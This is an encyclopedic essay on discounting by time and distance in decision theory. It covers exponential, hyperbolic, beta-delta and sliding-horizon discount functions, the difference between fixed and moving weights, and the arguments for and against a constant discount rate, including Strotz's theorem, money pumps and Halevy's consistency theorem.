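# Discounting by distance and delay: coherence, dynamic consistency and self-modification

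## What it means to discount by distance or delay

Discounting means giving an outcome less weight the further away it is in time or space. Most of the literature concerns time. People, firms and governments commonly value a benefit next year less than the same benefit today, and economists have argued since the nineteenth century over whether they should. People can also discount by distance, as when someone cares more about a flood in the next valley than about an equally bad flood on another continent. The main question for decision theory is whether an agent that discounts (a person, a household, a state, a machine) can have coherent preferences, and whether those preferences stay coherent as time passes and the agent moves.

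### Preferences over whole histories

Decision theory describes an agent by its preferences. The most general things an agent can prefer are whole histories of the world, each a complete account of what happens, where and when. The agent may also have to choose between lotteries, such as an even chance of one history or another. In 1947 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if an agent's preferences satisfy a few axioms, then some utility function represents them. This function gives each history a number, and the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected number.

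An agent's preferences at a given time are coherent if they satisfy the usual four axioms. The agent can compare any two options (completeness). If it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C (transitivity). If it ranks B between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B (continuity). If it prefers A to B, it also prefers a gamble containing A to the same gamble with B in A's place (independence).

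These axioms constrain how preferences fit together, but not their content. Callender's *The Normative Standard for Future Discounting* describes economists in the 1930s as taking each preference as an input and holding that only a set of preferences could be criticized, for inconsistency. An agent that cares only about the number of doughnuts in Leeds on Tuesdays satisfies the axioms if its preferences are consistent.

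One way to assign a number to a history, popular in AI research, is to give each stage a utility and add them up. The blog post *Aggregating utility across time* objects that the resulting ranking depends on where the scale has its zero. Eleven stages worth 1 each beat a single stage worth 10, but if we subtract 2 from every stage, the eleven stages total −11 and the single stage 8. The post favors giving a utility to the whole sequence, as a measure of how much the agent prefers that sequence to others. The axioms allow both methods, and adding up stages is one special way of ranking histories.

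Discounting usually enters through the sum. A discount function D gives the weight that the agent puts on a state of the world according to its delay. If the present is time s, and u is the utility of what happens at a single moment, the agent ranks histories by

$$U_s = \sum_{t \ge 0} D(t)\,u(x_{s+t}), \qquad D(0) = 1.$$

Callender compares D to an exchange rate that converts future currency into present currency. In his example, Homer values a doughnut tomorrow half as much as a doughnut today, so D(1) = 0.5. If one doughnut today is worth 1 unit to him, then two today are worth 2, one today and one tomorrow are worth 1.5, and two tomorrow are worth 1.

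### Four discount functions

Exponential discounting uses a constant rate, so D(t) = δᵗ, where δ is a number between 0 and 1. Each further year of delay removes the same proportion of the remaining value, just as compound interest adds the same proportion each year.

Hyperbolic discounting uses the discount function D(t) = 1/(1 + kt), where t is the delay. *Function-coherent gambles* (2025), a paper on the coherence of preferences between gambles, gives the discount rate at delay t as k/(1 + kt), which falls as the delay grows. With k = 0.1 and t in years, the rate is 10 per cent a year at zero delay, 5 per cent at ten years, and under 1 per cent at a hundred.

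Quasi-hyperbolic, or beta-delta, discounting gives a weight of 1 at delay 0 and βδᵗ at every later delay t, with β below 1, so everything later than now is reduced by the same extra factor β. Rasmusen (2008), in *Some Common Confusions about Hyperbolic Discounting*, traces the form to Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak, who used it in 1968 to discount between generations, and to David Laibson, who applied it within one person's life in 1997. Economists often call this form "hyperbolic" too, although its curve is not a hyperbola.

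Sliding-horizon discounting gives full weight to everything nearer than a horizon H and none to anything beyond it, so D(t) = 1 if t < H and 0 otherwise. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) calls this "constant horizon" discounting because the distance to the horizon never changes.

The weights below are for a 20-year horizon and the values Rasmusen chose to illustrate the three curves he compares.

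| Discount function | Now | 1 year | 10 years | 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential (δ = 0.92) | 1 | 0.92 | 0.43 | 0.0002 |
| Hyperbolic (k = 0.1) | 1 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| Beta-delta (β = 0.8, δ = 0.96) | 1 | 0.77 | 0.53 | 0.01 |
| Sliding horizon (H = 20) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The exponential and hyperbolic agents have similar weights for the first decade, but at a century the hyperbolic weight is about 380 times the exponential one. The beta-delta agent is the least patient of the four over one year but more patient than the exponential agent over a hundred years. Because of such reversals, Rasmusen thinks the question of which kind of discounter is more patient is badly formed. Lattimore and Hutter point out that hyperbolic weights shrink so slowly that they add up to infinity over an endless future. The weights in the other three rows have a finite total.

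Economists developed these functions for time. Callender remarks that the standard model has a conversion factor for time but none for space (or flavour). Mathematically, though, the functions also work for distance. If x is measured in kilometres instead of years, 1/(1 + kx) is a valid weight for a state of the world at distance x.

### Discounting utility and discounting money

A person may prefer £100 today to £100 in ten years without caring any less about her future self. The later money might never arrive, or inflation might reduce what it buys. At 3 per cent inflation a year, prices double in about 24 years. She could also invest £100 today and have more by then. Or she may expect to be richer. If her income is going to double, and an extra pound does half as much for a person with twice the income, then the later pound is worth half as much to her. These are all instrumental reasons.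 Pure discounting means giving a state less weight solely because of its distance or delay, after allowing for such reasons.

The nineteenth-century economist W. S. Jevons distinguished discounting a good because it is uncertain from discounting it merely because it is in the future. In his formula, which Callender reproduces, a person spreads a good over several periods so as to equalise the product v × p × q, where v is the benefit of a little more of the good in that period, p is the probability of getting it, and q is the fraction to which the benefit is reduced merely because it lies in the future. Jevons thought that a being of perfect good sense would take account of p and set q to 1. Philosophers who reject pure discounting say much the same today. *A Derivation of Exponential Temporal Discounting from Temporal Neutrality* explains that they accept an agent taking account of uncertainty,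 mortality and the growth of capital, since delay is then only a proxy for these factors.

The distinction between discounting money and discounting utility comes from Frank Ramsey's *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928). Ramsey considered a person who can borrow and lend at a yearly rate r. She must be equally pleased with an extra £1 now and an extra £(1 + r) in a year, because she can exchange one for the other. Her discount rate for money is therefore r, whatever her attitude to time. Her discount rate for utility may differ, because the benefit of an extra pound changes as her spending rises or falls.

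The formula alone does not show which kind of discounting an agent is doing. Lattimore and Hutter note that exponential weights suit an agent that has the same chance of dying at every step and does not care what happens after its death. So an agent with δ = 0.92 might be a pure discounter, or it might weigh all the years of its life equally and face an 8 per cent risk of death in each. Its choices could look the same either way, but the philosophical dispute is about the pure discounter.

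### Fixed weights and moving weights

In the formula for U above, the agent counts delay from the present, and the present moves. This matters more than the shape of the curve. The economist Robert Strotz made the point in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955), the starting point for most later work. He imagined looking forward to champagne on 26 September. If he gives that pleasure a certain weight because the date is many months away, the weight will probably rise as the day approaches, but it will stay the same if he chose it because 26 September is his birthday. Strotz added that economists had commonly overlooked this difference because it has no consequences in a theory that holds the present date fixed.

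Fixed weights, like those in the birthday example, attach to particular dates and places and stay the same as time passes and the agent moves. Moving weights depend on distance from the agent's current position in time or space. Suppose a woman who lives in Leeds donates to the upkeep of parks and cares more about nearer ones. If she measures distance from her house, she still ranks a park in Leeds above one in Exeter when she travels. If she measures from her current location, her ranking reverses at some point on the train to Exeter, though neither park has changed.

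A rate that varies is harmless so long as it belongs to dates. Rasmusen, planning in 2008 for his eight-year-old daughter, might discount her consumption at 10 per cent for each year up to 2015 and at 5 per cent from then until 2025, because he expects her to grow more patient. In 2014 he will still apply 5 per cent to the step from 2015 to 2016, and he will still like his plan. It would be otherwise if he applied 10 per cent to whichever seven years came next. That same step would then carry a rate of 5 per cent when he looked at it from 2008 and 10 per cent when he looked at it from 2014. On any single day the two policies can produce an identical list of weights, so an observer who sees only that day's list cannot tell which policy the agent follows. (Rasmusen stretches the word "exponential" to cover every weighting by date. Most authors keep it for a constant rate.)

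Lattimore and Hutter give a similar pair of agents. An agent that cares about nothing after 2050 has fixed weights, and its horizon gets closer every year. The sliding-horizon agent's weights move forward with time, so its horizon always stays the same distance away.

With a constant rate, the distinction doesn't affect what an agent that discounts by time does. When the present moves forward a year, every remaining weight grows by the same factor, so the agent's ranking of options stays the same. Discounting by distance is less simple, because an agent can walk towards one place and away from another, which raises the first place's weight and lowers the second's.

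### Coherence and dynamic consistency

Coherence concerns preferences at one time. An agent is dynamically consistent if the plan it ranks best now is still the one it ranks best later, provided it learns nothing unexpected. A person who cancels a picnic because the forecast has changed is therefore not being inconsistent. A preference reversal is a change in how an agent ranks two outcomes with fixed dates or locations that happens only because time has passed or the agent has moved.

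An agent can be coherent at every moment of its life and still reverse its preference between two rewards as time passes. For example, suppose the hyperbolic agent in the table, with k = 0.1, can choose between 10 units of utility in ten years and 10.8 units in eleven. The weights are 0.500 and 0.476, so the options are worth 5.00 and 5.14, and the agent plans to wait for the larger one. Ten years later, the smaller reward is available immediately at its full value of 10, while the larger is still a year away and worth 10.8 × 0.909, or 9.82. The agent now prefers the smaller reward, even though it has learned nothing new and made no arithmetic error.

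On both dates the agent's preferences satisfy the axioms, because each history gets a definite number and the agent ranks lotteries by the expected number. *Function-coherent gambles* reaches a compatible conclusion by a different argument: at any given delay the discount factor is a positive constant that multiplies a reward, so larger rewards remain better than smaller ones, whether the discount curve is hyperbolic or exponential. The agent has two utility functions, one for each date, and the axioms do not require them to agree.

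The consequences can be much worse than a slightly smaller reward. Lattimore and Hutter describe a sliding-horizon agent that cares only about the present step and the next one. It can collect its reward at any step, and the reward grows the longer it waits: 2/3 at the second step, 3/4 at the third, and so on towards 1. At the first step it plans to collect at the second. At the second step it sees that waiting one more step would bring a little more, so it waits again. It repeats this forever and receives nothing. An exponential agent in the same position waits until the gain from one more step no longer makes up for the discount, and then collects its reward.

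A person can violate stationarity without changing her mind. Stationarity is the condition that adding the same delay to two outcomes, at a single time of evaluation, leaves their ranking unchanged. Callender cites a common experimental finding that people prefer $100 now to $120 in a week, but prefer $120 in a year and a week to $100 in a year. These preferences violate stationarity, but a person holds both on the same day, and they concern different pairs of outcomes. *A Derivation of Exponential Temporal Discounting from Temporal Neutrality* supposes that a year later she still wants to wait the extra week, in which case her preference has not reversed. To predict that she will take the $100 instead, one must also assume time invariance, meaning that she ranks outcomes by their delay from the present in the same way whatever the date.

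### Ramsey, Samuelson and Strotz

The modern model has three main sources, and the first two did not recommend discounting. In a 1928 article, Ramsey asked how much of its income a nation should save. He called discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible" and attributed it to weakness of the imagination, but he allowed a constant rate in part of the analysis to see what followed. His reason for keeping the rate constant anticipates Strotz. If people discounted the first fifty years ahead of them at a higher rate than later years, people in 1928 would use the lower rate to compare enjoyments in 2000 with those in 2050. People in 2000 would use the higher rate for the same comparison, so the generations would disagree.

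Ramsey did discount the future in an after-dinner talk he gave before the article. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2023) discuss the talk and favour the economist Ken-Ichi Akao's explanation that Ramsey was expressing a personal discount rate there and writing about the public rate in the article.

In a short 1937 paper, Paul Samuelson introduced the discounting formula that economists still use. *Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility* (Fievet, 2021) shows that he wanted a way to measure utility, and brought in spending over time because it would force a person to reveal how large the differences in utility were. He made the discount rate constant "for simplicity", and called it "completely arbitrary" to assume that people maximise a discounted sum at all. He noticed that under his equations a person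 who discounts afresh from each new present will still make the decisions originally planned. But he disavowed any link with welfare, and wrote that the idea of such an exercise influencing ethical judgements of policy "deserves the impatience of modern economists". Economists may use a constant rate only out of habit. *A New Class of Problems in the Calculus of Variations* (2015) suggests that it came from the formula for compound interest, and adds that even in finance long-term and short-term rates differ.

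In 1955 Strotz asked whether a person who is free to reconsider a plan will carry it out, even if all her expectations come true. He answered that in general she will not, unless she discounts at a constant rate. Later economists took this as a reason to discount at a constant rate, which Samuelson had introduced as a simplification, and it became a standard of rationality.

There are now four competing views. One is that any fixed weighting of places and times is coherent, however peculiar, because the axioms govern only how preferences relate to one another. The usual view in economics since Strotz is that only a constant discount rate is rational, because an agent with any other rate will end up abandoning its own plans. Henry Sidgwick, and later Ramsey and John Rawls, thought that distance and delay should carry no weight in themselves. Callender and some other recent writers hold that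 discounting at a changing rate is often rational, and that an agent may be no worse off for having preferences that change over time.

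## The view that any fixed weighting of places and times is coherent

The most permissive of the four views follows almost directly from the axioms, which don't restrict where or when the things an agent cares about must happen. If an agent can coherently care only about what happens in Leeds on Tuesdays, it can also care much more about Leeds than about Exeter, or much more about this decade than about the next. A utility function that gives everything beyond the Moon a weight of one millionth is as coherent as one that weights every place equally.

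A defender can go further and deny that weighting by date is a separate part of an agent's preferences. Lattimore and Hutter describe an approach that drops discount functions and builds any taste for early or late consumption into the rewards. Suppose one agent gets 1 unit of utility from a doughnut and gives the year 2040 a weight of 0.5. Another agent doesn't discount, but gets only 0.5 units from a doughnut eaten in 2040. The two assign the same number to every history, so they have the same preferences. Anyone who calls the first agent irrational has to say the same of the second, which merely likes doughnuts less in 2040 than in other years.

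The axioms behind a well-defined utility function do not fix the discount weights. To get a constant discount rate, economists must add stationarity, the condition that delaying all options equally never changes their ranking, or some substitute for it. Callender (2023), in *Temporal Neutrality Implies Exponential Temporal Discounting*, explains that an exponential discount function represents preferences that satisfy both the axioms and stationarity. He thinks stationarity has little intuitive appeal as a norm, and tries to derive it from other premises.

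### Why fixed weights never cause a reversal

Coherence at one time is a low bar. The hyperbolic agent that planned to wait for 10.8 units and then took 10 was coherent on both dates. An agent with fixed weights also keeps to its plans, and the proof is short. Write its utility function as

$$V(h) = \sum_{p}\sum_{d} w(p,d)\,v_h(p,d).$$

Here h is a history, and v is local value, meaning how good things are at place p on date d in that history. The weight w(p, d) says how much the agent cares about that place on that date. The earlier function U had a subscript for the present date. V has none, and the agent's position doesn't appear in it either. (Assume that the total is finite, since endless futures raise a separate problem.)

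Suppose that at the start the agent compares every history it could bring about, finds that one of them, h\*, has the highest V, and sets out to bring it about. When it reconsiders some years later, every history still open to it is one it compared at the start, and none of them had a higher V than h\*. V has not changed, so the agent still ranks h\* best.

When the agent reconsiders, it need only compare the terms of V for future dates, using the weights those dates always had. V is the sum of these terms and the terms for past dates. All the histories still open share the same past, so the past terms add the same constant to each and cannot affect their order.

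Under uncertainty, a plan must specify what to do after each thing the agent might learn, and the agent ranks plans by expected V. Suppose it learns something to which it gave a probability of 20 per cent, and then finds a continuation 5 units better than the one in its plan. At the start, it could have adopted the same plan with the better continuation written in, and that plan would have been better by 0.2 × 5, or 1 unit. This contradicts our supposition that the original plan was the best one. The argument assumes that the agent revises its probabilities in the standard way, and that its beliefs about the world don't depend on which plan it is considering.

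None of this depends on the shape of w, which can fall, rise or jump, and can be zero almost everywhere. A trust might care only about one valley in the 2030s, so that w is 1 for the valley from 2030 to 2039 and 0 for every other place and date. In 2026 the trustees plan what to do in 2035. They can dredge the river, which will be worth 3 units a year from 2036, or plant an orchard, which will be worth 2 units a year from 2036 to 2039 and 100 a year from 2040. Over the four years that count, dredging brings 12 units and the orchard 8, so they plan to dredge.

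If the valley has enjoyed 20 units between 2030 and 2035, the totals are now 32 and 28, and dredging is still ahead by 4. The orchard's best years are much closer than they were in 2026, but they still have no weight. It makes no difference if the trustees have moved to Peru. In 2040 the trust becomes indifferent to how it uses any money left over. This isn't a change of mind, because the histories still open to it differ only in what happens after 2039, and it was already indifferent between them in 2026.

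The trust would let the next valley burn for a slightly better harvest in its own, and would let its own valley burn in 2040 for the same reason. One can dislike these aims, but the trust's preferences satisfy the axioms and it carries out its plans.

Lattimore and Hutter prove the converse for time: an agent that adds up weighted rewards is consistent in every environment only if each later list of weights is a constant multiple of the first day's weights for the remaining dates. In their proof, the agent chooses between rewards on two different dates, sized to be exactly equal by the first day's weights. If the ratio between the two weights later changed, the agent would then prefer one of the rewards. If the other reward were made very slightly larger, the agent would prefer it at first and abandon it later. A consistent agent must therefore keep the ratio the same for every pair of dates.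 The same argument applies to pairs of places if the agent's movements might change the ratio between their weights.

Small departures from fixed weights cause limited loss. Lattimore and Hutter show that if an agent's weights drift, its loss, judged by the first day's weights, is at most the sum of the step-by-step drift up to some late date, plus the gap between the first day's weights and that date's, plus the little value the plan still offered after that date. An exponential agent that makes small rounding errors in its weights therefore loses little.

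AI researchers sometimes choose fixed weights for the sake of consistency. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2018), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, give an agent a fixed lifetime. It adds up utility until a set date and doesn't care what happens afterwards, when "presumably the agent is then retired". They reject a sliding horizon because it leads to changes of plan. But their agents are part of the environment they reason about, so an agent's own action can be evidence about facts hidden from it. For these agents, they combine the fixed lifetime with a recursive calculation, in which the agent values each action by taking into account what it would do next. Lattimore and Hutter mention a practical drawback of a fixed lifetime, which is that someone has to know it in advance.

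### A hyperbola anchored to a date

If a fixed weighting can take any shape and still be coherent, it can be hyperbolic. This surprises people who have learnt that hyperbolic discounting causes reversals, and it surprised some participants in an exchange on the forum LessWrong. In *Is your time-discounting function a value, or a value parameter?*, the user PhilGoetz proposed that anything mathematically wrong is an error and not a value, and concluded that the only correct options are to discount exponentially or not at all. A commenter replied that an agent could avoid inconsistency by discounting according to absolute time instead of time from now. The commenter added that humans don't work this way, but an AI could be programmed to.

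One participant objected to the suggestion, saying that "distorting time won't prevent reversals of preference". The reply is correct and amounts to the proof above that an event's weight never changes if it depends only on the event's date. Another participant questioned the word "wrong" and suggested that PhilGoetz say only that non-exponential discounting is bad if preference reversals are inherently bad.

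Suppose two agents face the earlier choice between 10 units in 2036 and 10.8 units in 2037, and both use the hyperbolic weights 1/(1 + 0.1t). One always measures t from 2026, and the other measures it from the present.

| Agent | Values in 2026 | Values in 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Measures from 2026 | 5.00 and 5.14: plans to wait | 5.00 and 5.14: waits |
| Measures from the present | 5.00 and 5.14: plans to wait | 10.00 and 9.82: takes the 10 |

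By 2036, the second agent has raised its discount rate for the step to 2037 from 5 to 10 per cent, but the anchored agent has not.

Rasmusen constructs an anchored agent by taking the yearly rates from the same hyperbola (10 per cent for the first year, then 9, 8, 8, 7 and 7) and attaching them to dates. To an observer, the agent looks like a person who grows more patient with age. The rates could also rise over time. Rasmusen imagines discounting at 3 per cent now and at 15 per cent in 2058, when he expects to be senile and hardly aware of future consumption.

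Sorting discount functions by shape alone can therefore mislead. *‘Pure’ Time Preferences Are Irrelevant to the Debate over Time Bias*, a philosophical paper on whether people may care less about the future, states that typical hyperbolic functions create dynamic inconsistency and exponential ones don't. That is right for weights that move with the present, as they usually do in psychology and economics, but not for weights anchored to a date.

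### Adding up over places and dates

Writing V as a sum assumes that local values are additive, which is not one of the four axioms. Additivity means that what happens at one place and date contributes the same amount whatever happens elsewhere. The independence axiom sounds similar, but it concerns outcomes that exclude one another, such as a coin landing heads or tails, whereas what happens in two valleys or two years is part of a single history.

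A choice between two coin tosses can test whether an agent is additive. With the first toss, either both of two valleys flood or neither does. With the second, the first valley floods on heads and the second on tails. Each valley has an even chance of flooding under either toss, so an additive agent must be indifferent between them, even if it cares a hundred times more about the first valley than the second. A government that wants above all to avoid losing both valleys will prefer the second toss. Its preferences can satisfy all four axioms, but they can't be represented as a weighted sum of separate values for the two valleys, whatever the weights.

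Additivity also fails when an agent cares about variety, fairness or rarity. The last colony of a butterfly matters more than one colony among fifty, so the value of a colony in one valley depends on what happens in other valleys. Lattimore and Hutter use the example of a diner who prefers pizza to pasta but dislikes having the same food twice in a row. They still add up the rewards from each evening, but let each reward depend on the previous meal. This often works, but the value assigned to one place and time then depends partly on what happens at others.

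An agent that averages its stages instead of adding them is not additive either, and *Aggregating utility across time* gives examples of its odd preferences. Suppose a life has had six stages worth 10 each. Adding one miserable stage worth −5 brings the average to 7.9, while adding three passable stages worth 3 each brings it to 7.7, so the agent prefers to add the miserable stage. It also prefers a long life with every stage at −10 to a life with a single stage at −11. According to the post, someone might have such preferences, but rationality in general doesn't require them.

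Sometimes a weighted sum still works but needs more detailed weights. An agent might value health and comfort equally in 2026 and discount later health by a factor of 0.95 a year and later comfort by 0.80. Its weights for 2036 are then 0.60 and 0.11, so its plan for that year favours health by more than five to one. If it restarts the discounting in 2036, the two weights are equal again and it abandons the plan, even though each rate is constant. To keep to the plan, it needs separate weights for health and comfort on each date, and it must know how much time has passed since 2026.

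Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, studies artificial agents that serve several objectives or people. A reward is Markovian if it depends only on the present situation and action, not on what came before. Pitis proves from a set of axioms about how to combine objectives that one cannot in general merge Markovian rewards into a single Markovian reward when their discount factors may differ.

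Dynamic consistency doesn't require additivity, however. The main step of the proof was that the agent ranks the remaining histories by the same V as before, and this works for any fixed function of whole histories. But without additivity, the agent can no longer ignore the past when choosing, just as the diner has to remember last night's dinner before choosing tonight's.

### Whether coherence says enough

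The most serious objection to this view arises from the generality of the proof. If any function of whole histories is allowed, almost any behaviour maximises one. For example, the sliding-horizon agent puts off collecting its reward at every step and ends up with nothing. Yet it perfectly maximises a fixed function that assigns 1 to the history in which it puts off collecting for ever and 0 to all others. By this standard, even the worst case of dynamic inconsistency counts as pursuing a fixed goal.

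*What are we assuming about utility functions?*, a forum post about the concept's use in AI safety, credits this point to the researcher Rohin Shah's series on value learning. The post considers goal-directedness a more useful idea, because only some intelligent agents have it, whereas seemingly anything can be described as a utility maximiser. A commenter on the post looks for a way to exclude contrived utility functions and doesn't find one. The commenter rejects requiring the functions to be simple, because human values are complex, and limiting them to states of the world at a moment, because people care about entire histories and would prevent past suffering if they could. The commenter also rejects requiring that humans be able to understand the function, since an AI that worked out the values of an octopus might arrive at something quite alien.

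The best reply is that we seldom infer an agent's preferences from a single run of behaviour. A person can tell us what she wants, and we can watch her choose in other settings. The designers of an artificial agent may have written down its reward. Once we know from such evidence that the sliding-horizon agent wants the reward and not the experience of waiting, its failure to collect the reward is a real failure. Lattimore and Hutter likewise take the rewards as given when they define consistency. They call an agent consistent only if its plans hold in every possible environment, and the sliding-horizon agent fails this test.

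This reply preserves the concept of consistency by restricting the objects of preference, but the choice of restriction can then decide whether weighting by date is allowed. If the description of an outcome may include its date, an agent can coherently value a flood in 2031 and an identical flood in 2032 differently. If the two floods must count as the same outcome, an agent that weights them differently gives one outcome two values, so only equal weights are coherent. The axioms take the list of outcomes as given, so they cannot settle which description is right. The claim that any fixed weighting is coherent is true on the first description, which is the normal one in decision theory. Someone who thinks that dates and places can't matter in themselves will reject that description, and needs an argument from outside the axioms to do so.

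### The choice of an anchor

A related complaint is that an anchor date is arbitrary, and the choice of anchor does affect decisions. An agent with the hyperbola above, anchored to 2026 and choosing between 10 units in 2036 and 10.3 in 2037, discounts the year between them at 5 per cent and takes the 10. If the anchor were 1926, the rate would be 0.8 per cent and the agent would wait. Two agents with the same curve and the same tastes could disagree permanently because their makers switched them on in different years. The formula also fails for dates before the anchor, since it requires dividing by zero at the date ten years earlier. This doesn't affect an agent that starts making choices at the anchor date or later, because it cannot change anything before then.

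One reply is that there is often a reason for choosing a particular anchor, though this defends only some fixed weightings and the view covers all of them. A trust may measure time from its founding, and a parent from the birth of a child. Rasmusen's rates for his daughter depend on her age, and the Leeds woman measures distance from the house where she lives.

A more thorough reply is that the anchor is arbitrary but this doesn't matter for coherence. Every discounting agent has some number that it can't justify, such as a yearly factor of 0.92 instead of 0.93. An agent with moving weights also has an anchor, the present, and replaces it every day. According to *‘Pure’ Time Preferences Are Irrelevant to the Debate over Time Bias*, the dispute depends on whether we can criticise the content of preferences at all. The complaint about anchors is a criticism of content, so it might show that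 an agent's concerns are foolish or unfair, but not that they conflict with one another.

Exponential discounting does have an advantage here, because its rankings are the same from any starting date. With any other curve, an agent that wants to keep to its plans has to remember the date it is counting from.

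## The view that only a constant discount rate is rational

An exponential agent needs no anchor date to keep to its plans. For this reason, most economists since Strotz have held that a rational agent discounts at a constant rate or not at all.

They criticise only preferences that conflict, so they leave the rate itself open. Suppose a woman halves the value of a reward for every week of delay. She then gives a reward a year away less than a million-billionth of its full value. She may well wreck her health and her finances, but her preferences don't conflict, so she meets the standard. As Callender remarks, the only sure virtue of an exponential discounter is that she doesn't depart from her original plan, and that plan may be terrible. So the argument for a constant rate has to start from agents that abandon their plans.

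### A reversal and a money pump

Suppose an agent weights a reward t days away by 1/(1 + t), and can choose either 10 units of utility on day 10 or 15 units on day 11. On day 0 the weights are 1/11 and 1/12, so the options are worth 0.91 and 1.25, and the agent plans to take the 15. On day 9 both are worth 5. On day 10 the smaller reward is worth 10 and the larger one 7.5, so the agent takes the 10.

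A trader who knows the agent's weights can profit from this. Suppose the agent starts with a voucher for the 10 units. On day 0 the trader offers to exchange it for a voucher for the 15, for a fee of 0.1 units payable at once. The agent values the exchange at 0.34, so it accepts. On day 10 the trader offers to undo the exchange for another 0.1. The agent now values the smaller reward 2.5 more than the larger one, so it accepts again. It ends up with the 10 units it started with, minus two fees. It would have done better to refuse both offers, whichever day's weights we use to judge.

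This is a money pump, and the trader can run it again with two new dates. (It works only if the agent fails to foresee the second offer, and some philosophers deny that being open to such trades is irrational.)

An exponential agent can't be made to pay both fees, however steeply it discounts. On day s it values the two rewards at 10δ¹⁰⁻ˢ and 15δ¹¹⁻ˢ. Dividing both by δ¹⁰⁻ˢ leaves 10 and 15δ, neither of which depends on s. If δ is above 2/3, the agent prefers the 15 on every day, so it pays the first fee and refuses the second. If δ is below 2/3, as it is for an agent that halves the value of a reward for each day of delay, the agent prefers the 10 on every day and refuses the first offer. If δ is exactly 2/3, the agent is indifferent and won't pay for either exchange.

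A longer chain of trades can't exploit the exponential agent either. The agent still ranks all future outcomes as it did on day 0, so each trade it accepts is an improvement by that same ranking, and a series of improvements can't leave it with what it started with minus the fees.

But the same is true of any agent with fixed weights. For example, the trust that cared only about its valley in the 2030s would never pay to undo an exchange it had paid to make. The money pump is therefore an argument against hyperbolic discounting only when delay is measured from the present, rather than from a fixed date.

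### Why the curve must be exponential

Strotz's theorem concerns agents whose weights depend only on delay. It states that if such an agent never reverses its preferences, its discount function must be exponential. For whole days and positive weights, the proof takes a few lines. Choose a reward a due in t days and a reward b due one day later, with sizes that make the agent exactly indifferent:

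$$a\,D(t) = b\,D(t+1).$$

Now let t days pass. The reward a is due at once and b is due tomorrow. Since the agent's ranking hasn't changed, it is still indifferent, so a D(0) = b D(1). Combining the two equations gives

$$\frac{D(t+1)}{D(t)} = \frac{D(1)}{D(0)} = D(1).$$

Each further day of delay therefore multiplies the weight by the same number. If we call that number δ, then D(1) = δ, D(2) = δ², and in general D(t) = δᵗ.

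The proof also shows how to find a reversal. With the hyperbola above, delaying a reward from day 10 to day 11 multiplies its weight by 11/12 when the agent evaluates it on day 0, but by 1/2 when the agent evaluates it on day 10. The agent will therefore plan to wait and then change its mind whenever the later reward is between about 9 and 100 per cent larger than the earlier one. The reward of 15 is in that range, since it is 50 per cent larger than the reward of 10.

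The proof doesn't require δ to be less than 1. An agent that doesn't discount has δ = 1, a constant discount rate of zero, and is as safe from reversals as any other exponential agent.

Lattimore and Hutter generalise Strotz's theorem to agents whose discount function changes with age, because they want to cover people who become less short-sighted as they grow older. The condition they proved lets an agent rescale its original weights but not change their proportions. If the weights also depend only on delay, the discount function must be exponential, which is Strotz's result.

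Under this condition, discounting at a constant rate on every date is not enough to prevent preference reversals, because the rate can change between dates. Suppose a man discounts all future years by a factor of 0.90 per year when he is 20, and by 0.95 when he is 40. He can have 10 units at the age of 50 or 10.8 at 51. At 20 he multiplies the later reward by 0.90 to compare it with the earlier one, gets 9.72, and prefers the 10. At 40 he gets 10.26 and prefers to wait, even though his discount function was exponential on both dates. Rasmusen's plan for his daughter avoided this reversal because he applied the lower rate to her later years from the beginning.

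The sliding horizon also violates Lattimore and Hutter's condition. When the horizon reaches a new date, that date's weight jumps from 0 to 1, and no rescaling turns 0 into 1. This can lead to endless delay, as it does for the agent that looks two steps ahead. An exponential agent with a factor of 0.9 per step, facing the same rewards of 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and 4/5 at the first four steps, does not delay forever. Seen from the first step, those rewards are worth 0.50, 0.60, 0.61 and 0.58, and later ones are worth even less. The agent plans to collect at the third step, and it does.

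Lattimore and Hutter add that programmers routinely use sliding horizons, as in game-playing programs that search a fixed number of moves ahead. These programs seldom run into serious problems, presumably because few games keep offering a slightly better prize for waiting. An agent with an exponential discount function also loses little by ignoring everything beyond a sufficiently distant horizon.

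### Stationarity, invariance and consistency

Economists have also derived the constant rate from axioms, much as von Neumann and Morgenstern derived expected utility. Tjalling Koopmans did so in 1960 for streams of consumption, and Peter Fishburn and Ariel Rubinstein did so in 1982 for single dated rewards. Fishburn and Rubinstein use five axioms. Because of the fifth, stationarity, the agent must rank rewards by δᵗu(x), where x is the reward and t is its delay. Callender found a textbook that calls the five "axioms of rationality for time discounting".

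Stationarity doesn't look like a requirement of rationality. Suppose a diner would rather have fish, vegetables and fish on three successive evenings than vegetables, fish and vegetables. On Koopmans's version of the axiom, she must keep this preference if we add the same meal to the start of both menus. If that meal is fish, the menu she preferred now begins with fish twice in a row. Callender sees nothing irrational in her switching to the other menu, even if she would enjoy the second fish as much as the first. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz thinks that stationarity, unlike time consistency, has no intuitive appeal.

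So the holders of this view need to connect stationarity to a more attractive principle. In *Time Consistency*, Halevy (2015) proved a short theorem that makes this connection and shows what assumptions it requires. The theorem can be explained with three choices a person might face.

| Choice | Day on which she chooses | Options |
|---|---|---|
| Near | Today | $100 today, or $110 in a week |
| Distant | Today | $100 in four weeks, or $110 in five |
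| Revisited | Four weeks from now | $100 at once, or $110 a week later |

Stationarity requires her to give the same answer to the near and distant choices, because they differ only by an equal delay to both payments. Time invariance requires the same answer to the near and revisited choices, because they differ only in the calendar date. Consistency requires the same answer to the distant and revisited choices, because they concern the same two payments. If any two of these pairs match, the third must too. Halevy's theorem extends this to all amounts and dates, so that any two of stationarity, time invariance and consistency imply the third.

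So an agent can be consistent and still violate stationarity, provided it also violates time invariance. An agent that discounts by the anchored hyperbola of the last section is an example. Strotz's theorem assumes time invariance, since it takes weights to depend only on delay, but economists often report it without this condition, as a proof that a plan is consistent if and only if the agent discounts exponentially. Halevy remarks that most of the literature has made this assumption without stating it.

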